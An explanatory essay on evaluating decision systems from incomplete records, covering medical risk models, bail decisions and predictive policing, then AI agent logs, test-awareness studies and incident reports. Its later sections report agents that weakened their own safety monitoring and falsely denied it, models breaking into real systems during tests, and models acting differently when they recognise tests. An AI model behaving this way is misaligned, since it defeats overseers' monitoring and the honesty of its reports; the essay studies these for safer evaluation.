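One program learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked well enough to lower their death rate below that of other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

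Testing the model on more patients wouldn't have exposed the error, because those patients had received the same care. On one of the project's data sets, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method, but the project still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma rule too, but researchers could see the rule and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually intensive care, and a network might then have recommended sending them home.

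Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible but still human-readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. It predicted deaths slightly better than logistic regression, but it learned the asthma rule again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspect the same cause, since such patients may get care earlier.

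An expert can delete the asthma rule or reverse it. Deleting it treats asthma as harmless, and reversing it requires an estimate of the extra risk from a source other than the patient records. Few of the patients with asthma went without intensive care, so the records contain little evidence about what would happen if they did.

Doctors' judgment also affected which values were missing from these records. The model gave a lower risk to patients with no blood urea measurement, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. If a hospital began testing everyone, or stopped testing to save money, missing values would mean something different, and the predictions would change even if the patients were the same.

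### Sepsis models that follow the doctors

A warning system can also seem accurate because it detects that doctors are already worried. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) studied the software company Epic's sepsis model, which many US hospitals use. The model calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics.

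The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of them. In 85% of those cases, doctors had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers used the first such order as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis, and calculated the model's accuracy at three cut-off points:

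| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5. Before doctors acted, about one in twenty flagged patients had sepsis, roughly the same rate as among all patients.

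Some of the drop occurred because less information is available early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and background information but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third rows, a smaller drop than Epic's. This suggests that the Epic model relied partly on what doctors had done.

The bottom row may slightly understate the score's accuracy. The study used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients who never developed sepsis often stayed for days and so had more chances to get a high score. This could help explain an AUC below 0.5. The study also covers only one medical centre, and doctors sometimes order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis. But these problems are unlikely to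 explain the whole fall from 0.87.

Other evidence suggests that the formal criteria come too late to be a good target. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis.

A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a sepsis warning leads doctors to treat a patient before sepsis develops, it looks like a false alarm in the records. Analysts can exclude data from after treatment began, so that the model gets no credit for detecting what doctors already suspected, but they still can't tell which apparent false alarms prevented sepsis.

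### Bail decisions that hide outcomes

The hospitals knew what happened to every patient, but courts have only partial records. In a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only those who go home can miss a court date or commit a new crime. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, made bail a standard example of selective labels, where the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the very system it is supposed to improve.

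Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Lakkaraju's team and another led by Jon Kleinberg used these differences to compare algorithms with judges, a method they called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. A stricter judge releases 70 of another 100, and 15 of the 70 break the rules. The analyst has an algorithm choose 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, then counts how many of the remaining 70 broke the rules. If 12 did, the algorithm has done better than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

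This works because the algorithm only makes the lenient judge's policy stricter, so every outcome the method needs is on record. The method can't evaluate an algorithm that would release any of the ten people the lenient judge detained. Those ten detentions also contribute to the result, so the method compares the stricter judge with a combination of the lenient judge and the algorithm. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) describes the method as a heuristic and reports that algorithms outperformed some judges in the earlier studies.

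### What differences between judges reveal

An analyst may also want to know how much misconduct there would be if judges released everyone. Each judge's records give the usual worst-case limits, with none or all of the detained defendants breaking the rules. With random assignment, all judges see the same mix of defendants, so the true rate must lie within every judge's limits at once:

| Judge | Released | Released and broke the rules | Limits if everyone were released |
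|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 27% | 27% to 37% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 30% to 50% |
| C | 60% | 12% | 12% to 52% |

Combining the data from all three judges narrows the range to between 30% and 37%. Manski's example with three doctors used the same calculation, but the analyst had to assume that the groups were alike, whereas random assignment gives a reason to believe that here.

Judge B is stricter than Judge A but still raises the lower limit, which can happen only if B releases some people whom A would detain. Statistical tests frequently reject economists' common assumption that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, prove that making this assumption wouldn't narrow the limits for a policy of releasing everyone.

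They apply the method to almost 600,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 69.7% of black defendants, and 32.9% of those released committed misconduct, meaning they missed a court date or were arrested again. Based on pooled data from all the judges, the misconduct rate would be between 22.9% and 53.2% if every black defendant were released. Using the differences between judges narrows this range to between 32.3% and 43.5%, or 29.2% to 49.1% after allowing for sampling error. For white defendants, the range is 28.1% to 39.2%.

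Among black defendants whom judges detained, between 30.8% and 67.9% would have broken the rules, so this group could be about as risky as the people judges released, or twice as risky. An earlier study fitted curves to the judges' results and extended them to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Using this method, Kolesár and colleagues estimate 40.0% to 43.6% for black defendants, depending on the curve. These estimates are much more precise than the limits, but the extra precision comes from the shape of the curve.

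Another assumption also gives a single number. Going from Judge C to Judge A releases 30 more people per hundred and adds 15 violations, a rate of 50%. If A releases everyone C would, this is the risk among the people they disagree about. Chen and colleagues work out when such a ratio also gives the risk for all defendants: among people with the same recorded characteristics, the hidden information that makes judges disagree must be unrelated to risk.

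They consider this assumption very strong, and it is false in the example, where 50% is above the upper limit of 37%. In New York's records, the corresponding ratio for black defendants is 49.7%, also above the estimated upper limit of 43.5%. Judges seem to disagree mostly about people who are riskier than average.

Analysts don't know a judge's true leniency, so they estimate it from the same cases whose outcomes they are studying. With many judges, this can bias the result. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) recommends a "jackknife" method designed to avoid this bias.

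### Small changes can be harder to predict than large ones

If New York told the stricter 90% of its judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%, the change would be smaller than releasing everyone, but we could learn even less from the data about the people it would free. Anywhere from 0 to 100% of them might break the rules, because the stricter judges could meet the quota by choosing people whom no judge had released before. Universal release doesn't add this uncertainty, because judges wouldn't choose whom to free.

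Kolesár and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that, under the quota, a stricter judge would detain at most 2.5% of the black defendants whom a lenient judge releases. The misconduct rate among newly released black defendants would then be between 44.9% and 58.0%. Allowing for sampling error widens this range to between 26.3% and 76.7%.

The 2.5% comes from a model fitted to panels of appeal judges in São Paulo. Judges on a panel may influence one another, while a bail judge in New York decides alone, so disagreement in New York could well be higher. If the city instead reassigned every case to its most lenient judges, the answer could be estimated directly from those judges' existing records. An estimated 53.2% of the additional black defendants released would break the rules. Two policies with the same release rate can therefore differ greatly in how much we can learn about them from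 the records.

The same problem can arise even when no outcome is hidden. Records from Suffolk County, Massachusetts, show whether defendants faced a new criminal complaint within two years, whether or not prosecutors pursued the original minor charge. A quota for dropping more cases could change the complaint rate by up to 9 percentage points in either direction, because nobody knows which cases prosecutors would drop. Reassigning cases to the most lenient prosecutors would lower the rate by an estimated 1.7 points.

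### Choosing an algorithm without knowing the missing outcomes

An analyst can sometimes improve a decision rule without learning the hidden outcomes. Suppose judges released 80% of a certain kind of defendant, and 10% of the whole group were released and broke the rules. Even if every detained defendant would have broken them too, the total would be only 30%. An algorithm that predicts misconduct for everyone in this group is therefore wrong at least 70% of the time, and switching its prediction to no misconduct would reduce that to at most 30%.

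*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends this reasoning to algorithms that must be accurate and fair to two groups. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and unfairness by how much the rate of each decision differs between the groups. The paper gives a test for whether the present algorithm could be on the frontier, meaning that no alternative improves one measure without worsening another. The test assumes nothing about how judges chose whom to release. If an algorithm that makes yes-or-no decisions fails the test, the paper constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

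Under stronger assumptions, the data identify the whole frontier for any measure of accuracy or fairness. The assumptions are that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk whether or not the judge released them, and that each kind of person had some chance of release. The first assumption fails if judges act on unrecorded signs of risk.

The overlap requirement is a problem even when the records include everything that influenced the decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even then, and suggests filling some of the gaps by using cases on which experts consistently agree. For instance, if every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, the analyst could assume that such defendants would have broken the rules if released. This may be reasonable when the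 experts have good grounds for agreeing, but a prejudice that they all share would enter the data as if it were an observed outcome.

### Patrols that create their own records

Even among people whom judges release, new arrests are an imperfect measure of new crime, because arrests depend partly on where police look. Police may use earlier arrests to decide where to look.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a city has two districts, A and B, each with its own colour. Each day, the police draw a ball, send an officer to the district with that colour and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

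If districts A and B have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Early luck determines the share, and later data don't correct it. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get about 52% of patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that its share instead approaches 100%.

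That result describes the very long run. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B's share would typically be about 69% after the police had found a million crimes, which would take more than 25,000 years at one visit a day. A large force would reach the long-run result sooner. So would a system that discards old data, because new crimes then make up more of its records. In simulations where 1% of the balls disappeared each day, the police were sending almost all patrols to the busier district within 1,000 days, although it had only 57% of the crime.

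Including crimes reported by residents can limit the problem, since these reports don't require a patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, the urn model gives B 53.6% of patrols, only slightly more than the correct 52.4%. But residents of some districts may be less willing to call the police, and more patrols may change how often people call.

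Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding more of the discoveries from districts that get more patrols. Suppose districts A and B both have a 10% chance of a discovery per visit, and A gets 900 of 1,000 visits. The police find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of visits leaves about 9 from each. Dividing each count by the district's own share of visits would also make them equal, at about 100 each, without discarding about 82 records. This is inverse-propensity weighting, and Ensign and colleagues point out that their correction is a version of it.

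The correction requires some patrols in both districts and assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in each. If drug dealing happens on the street in A and indoors in B, officers may find only half as large a share of it in B. The corrected records will then make B look half as bad as it is, and the error can't be detected from the patrol data alone.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed in 2016 that a real policing algorithm could behave this way. They ran PredPol, a commercial system used by several US cities, on Oakland's past crime records. To represent drug crime that the police hadn't found, they created an artificial population of likely drug users from public health data. When they added crimes discovered by simulated patrols to the records, PredPol kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the assumed crime rates.

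Ensign and colleagues used the same data and software to test their correction. In 300 simulated runs, each lasting a year, PredPol's uncorrected predictions varied wildly and didn't settle at the right shares of crime. With the correction, they varied around the right shares but were still noisy.

Both studies started with real police records from Oakland but simulated the patrols, the discoveries and the "true" crime rates. They are good evidence that an algorithm of this type can skew its own predictions through the patrols it directs, and that the correction works when officers find crime at the true rate. They don't measure how much feedback occurred in any city that used PredPol. To measure that, a police force could send a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen places and compare what they find there with the predictions, though it would still find only the crimes that officers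 can detect.

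## Logs and incident reports from AI agents

Companies that run AI agents often log each action an agent takes and how each task ends. They also keep changing their agents, for example by adding a rule about which actions to allow or by replacing the model. Before each change, they need to know how much harm the changed agent would do, but they have logs only from the current agent.

### Replaying a log under a new rule

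*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much existing logs can reveal about the effects of a new rule. Each episode in the logs records one task from start to finish. The current rule allows every action, and the new rule would refuse any action with a risk score above some threshold. After a refusal, the new rule could either end the episode (a stopping rule) or let the agent try something else (a retry rule).

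To replay an episode, the analyst goes through it step by step and works out what the new rule would have done with each recorded action. The agent doesn't run again. The replay ends at the first step where the two rules differ, because the rest of the log follows from an action that the new rule would have refused. There are three cases:

- Agreement: the new rule allows every action, so the outcome is the one in the log.
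- Stop: the new rule ends the episode. Any earlier harm still counts, and the operator must declare what happens after the stop.
- Continuation: the new rule refuses an action and the agent carries on. The log doesn't show what it would do next.

The method is related to the g-formula, which is used for medical records, and it needs two assumptions. Invariance means that everything apart from the rules stays the same, including the model, the tools and the mix of tasks. No anticipation means that the agent behaves as before until the old and new rules first differ.

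For one stopping rule, replaying 1,000 episodes predicted harm in 3.9% of them, and harm occurred in 3.0% of 1,000 live episodes. Zhao and colleagues explicitly assumed that a stopped episode does no further harm, and the live runs didn't test this. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database, for example, might leave the database broken. The rule would have stopped 372 of the 1,000 replayed episodes before any harm. If a share p of these caused harm after being stopped, the total harm rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × p, which exceeds 10% when p is above about 16%.

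The timing of harm also matters when evaluating a stopping rule. A rule that would have stopped an episode at step 3 would have prevented harm at step 5 but not at step 2, and a log that records only whether harm occurred is the same in both cases. Using the timing, the analyst counted 12 of 300 replayed episodes as harmful, including one with an unclear outcome, which gives a 95% upper limit of 6.4% on the harm rate. Without the timing, the analyst had to count 37, and the limit rose to 15.9%.

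More episodes of the same kind wouldn't remove this ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues prove that a log may treat two episodes as identical only if they would contribute equally to the result under the new rule. But the log doesn't have to include the timing if it can be worked out later. In a simulated airline booking system, a program recovered the timing for all 1,200 episodes by checking the logged actions.

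### Rerunning what the log leaves open

The main experiment used 7,200 episodes from an agent working in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Harm meant breaking the sandbox's written policy, which happened in 34.5% of episodes. The stricter of the two retry rules considered matched the log in 4,271 episodes, 387 of them harmful. In another 92, it refused only the last action, and harm had already occurred in 23 of these. The outcome under this rule was unresolved for the other 2,837 episodes.

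If the agent caused harm in every open episode, the harm rate would be (387 + 23 + 2,837)/7,200 = 45.1%. If it gave up after every refusal, only earlier harm would count, and the rate would be 10.0%. The present rate of 34.5% falls between these two, so we can't tell from the log alone whether the stricter rule would reduce harm.

The researchers had saved copies of the sandbox during the original runs. They restored each open episode to the point of the first refusal and let the agent continue under the new rule. It caused harm in 730 of the 2,837, so the estimate was (387 + 23 + 730)/7,200 = 15.8%. They fixed their predictions before looking at the live results:

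| | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a refusal | 1,032 | 2,929 |
| Harm rate from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

They had also decided in advance to approve a rule only if the 95% limits put harm at 25% or less and task success at 37% or more. They could not decide on either rule from the log alone. With the reruns, they approved the stricter rule and rejected the looser one, and the live runs led to the same decisions. An analyst who treated every refusal as a stop would have put the looser rule's harm rate just under 25% and approved it.

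In all four tests of the method, including one with another agent and one in the airline system, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted from the reruns. The gap is small, but a cautious operator would add a margin to the predictions.

Reruns also depend on how closely the restored sandbox matches the original, and the researchers compared only the files. For the stricter rule, 39% of episodes were open and the estimate was 9.2 points below the limit. Ignoring sampling error, the decision would hold even if the reruns' harm rate were off by as much as 23 points (0.092/0.39). If the error could be larger than that, no number of reruns can settle the decision.

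The reruns needed about half as many calls to the agent as the smallest live test that would reliably have reached both decisions, not counting the calls used to create the log. If the operator had to create the log first, the live test would need fewer calls in total. Companies with agents already in use have logs, but they may not have saved copies of each agent's surroundings, which took up about 440 gigabytes in this experiment.

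These results come from two simulated environments and one family of models, with agents that weren't trying to evade oversight. They don't show how well the method would work for an agent that behaves strategically, or outside a sandbox, where it is harder to restore everything an action has changed.

### When the surroundings or the model change

Agents that share a workspace can affect one another's harm rates. Zhao and colleagues had one agent start a task and a second one finish it. The second agent broke the policy in 17.8% of runs from a clean start, 11.5% when it took over from the first agent, and about 11.8% when it started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace. Both agents broke the policy in 8.5% of the joint runs, compared with the 2% expected if their violations were independent.

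In longer episodes, a retry rule has more chances to choose a different action from the one logged. In one set of 600 episodes, 77% matched the rule at the first step but only 57% matched it over 40 steps, and the range of possible harm rates under the rule widened to between 4.3% and 47.3%.

Replay fails almost completely when the model changes. In one test, the original model reproduced all 99 episodes when given the same inputs, and a new model reproduced none. The original model reproduced only two after a change in the software that ran it, and only one after a change in numerical precision.

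Even without exact replay, an operator can use the logs to find realistic situations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with older OpenAI models, cut each one off before a reply, had a newer model write that reply, and counted how often the newer model misbehaved. The method covers only one reply, so it misses how the conversation might then have gone differently.

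Across several models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service.

The method didn't clearly beat the simple guess that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour overall, but it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones an operator most needs to know about.

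Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. The chance of seeing even one such failure is about 10%. If the simulation found none, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at three in a million, which is thirty times the true rate.

### Agents that can tell a test from real use

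The no-anticipation assumption fails if an agent learns about a rule and changes its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks with and without telling the agent about the stopping rule in its instructions. The rule ended 181 episodes when the agent was told and 153 when it wasn't. Replaying the logs from the runs without the announcement would therefore have predicted too few stops for the announced rule.

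Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 episodes either way, but with so few cases the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers also note that the agent may have reacted to the changed wording of its instructions rather than to what it learned about the rule.

Tests before release raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real use. It recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. The harm rates are then

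in tests: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 1.1%

in real use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%

With 10,000 tests, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.3%. More tests would narrow it but not move it closer to 9.6%. The tests come close to lacking overlap, because only about 100 of the 10,000 show how the agent acts when it thinks the situation is real, and the tester doesn't know which ones.

The recognition rates in this example are realistic for some tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. It labelled the researchers' reruns of real conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real conversations, which is another advantage of their method.

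In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts into the two groups. The best AUC, the same ranking measure used for hospital prediction models, was 0.83 overall and as high as 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

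Li and colleagues used newer material and found AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models. In each of the three commercial families they tested, the newest model scored highest. Questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, and scores also varied with which model had written the real-use transcripts. Those transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

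An agent that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted or act on it. But there is some evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about tests changed how often it acted covertly.

An agent may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The same paper reports findings by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for the older version, but it mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A tester who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer version recognised tests less often.

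Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a simple classifier to separate test questions from ordinary chat based on the internal activity of six models with public weights. The classifier achieved an AUC above 0.7 for each model, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it recognised a test. The classifier may have partly picked up differences in style, so its success is weaker evidence of recognition than asking a model directly.

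Some developers compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in real use and in most evaluations, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

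A test can still be informative when the agent recognises it as a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that if the task itself makes an agent suspicious, the same task will make it suspicious in real use too. The test would then represent real use fairly well, if both had the same mix of tasks. But many of the most serious risks involve tasks that nobody yet gives to these agents, so there is no real use to compare the tests with.

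### Records the agent can alter

Everything so far depends on the log being correct. In their 2024 paper on guardrails, Bengio and colleagues consider a system that learns about harm from labels, and they compare two theories of what those labels mean. One theory is that an event is labeled "harm" when harm occurs, and the other is that it is labeled "harm" when the recording process registers harm.

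Suppose the two theories start out equally likely. As long as the recording process works, both predict the same data, so the odds between them stay even, as in the two-worlds argument.

The first recording failure does separate the theories, but it favours the wrong one. In the earlier example, a quick restart leaves an outage unrecorded. Other data, such as user complaints, make it 99% certain that there was an outage, but the label records none. That label had a 1% chance under the first theory and a 100% chance under the second, so the odds are now 100 to 1 in favour of the second, under which hiding an outage is as good as preventing one.

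After two such failures, the first theory, which counts real harm, has a posterior of about 0.01%. A guardrail with the 0.05% cut-off from the earlier example of the strong Bayesian bound would now exclude it.

Bengio and colleagues therefore focus on the period before any failure, when a low enough cut-off makes both theories very likely to be on the guardrail's list. The guardrail uses the higher of their risk estimates, so it could block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the first theory also counts tampering as harm. But it must identify that attempt in advance, without any earlier example.

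ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In each, an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

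Either agent's records could become less reliable even if it didn't mean to hide anything. Harm that occurs after an agent weakens monitoring is less likely to appear in the logs, and the false denial shows that an operator can't safely rely on the agent to report what the logs missed. Records that the agent can't change, such as customer complaints or logs on a separate system, are better evidence.

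### What incident reports can show

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to discount or misread signs that their surroundings were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly.

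Any one of these four well-documented cases is enough to show that such models do not always stop when they encounter signs of a real target. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its testing before release.

An incident's cause is harder to establish than its occurrence. Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. After further analysis, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs.

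Case reports are also a poor guide to how often something happens, because people can report only what they find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. A search of 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious.

Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither figure measures the risk in ordinary use, because the first covers only security tests in which Anthropic thought a model might have had internet access, and the second includes a huge number of transcripts from other kinds of work. The ABC News account doesn't include the number of tasks OpenAI's agents carried out, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

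Reruns can show whether an incident was typical. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when researchers restarted it from the same point many times, it stopped in only about 5.5% of runs.

Anthropic also recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulation. The model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly. Recognising the test may have made the models behave worse, so the results could overstate the danger in real use.

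Even a perfect simulation would supply only half of the answer:

harm rate in real use = (how often such conditions arise) × (how often the agent then causes harm)

Suppose the agent causes harm in 30% of the tasks where the conditions arise. If they arise in one task per million, the agent causes 0.3 harms per million tasks. If they arise in one task per thousand, it causes 300 per million. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions arise. To find out, an operator would have to examine a random sample of ordinary tasks, using records that the agent can't alter.
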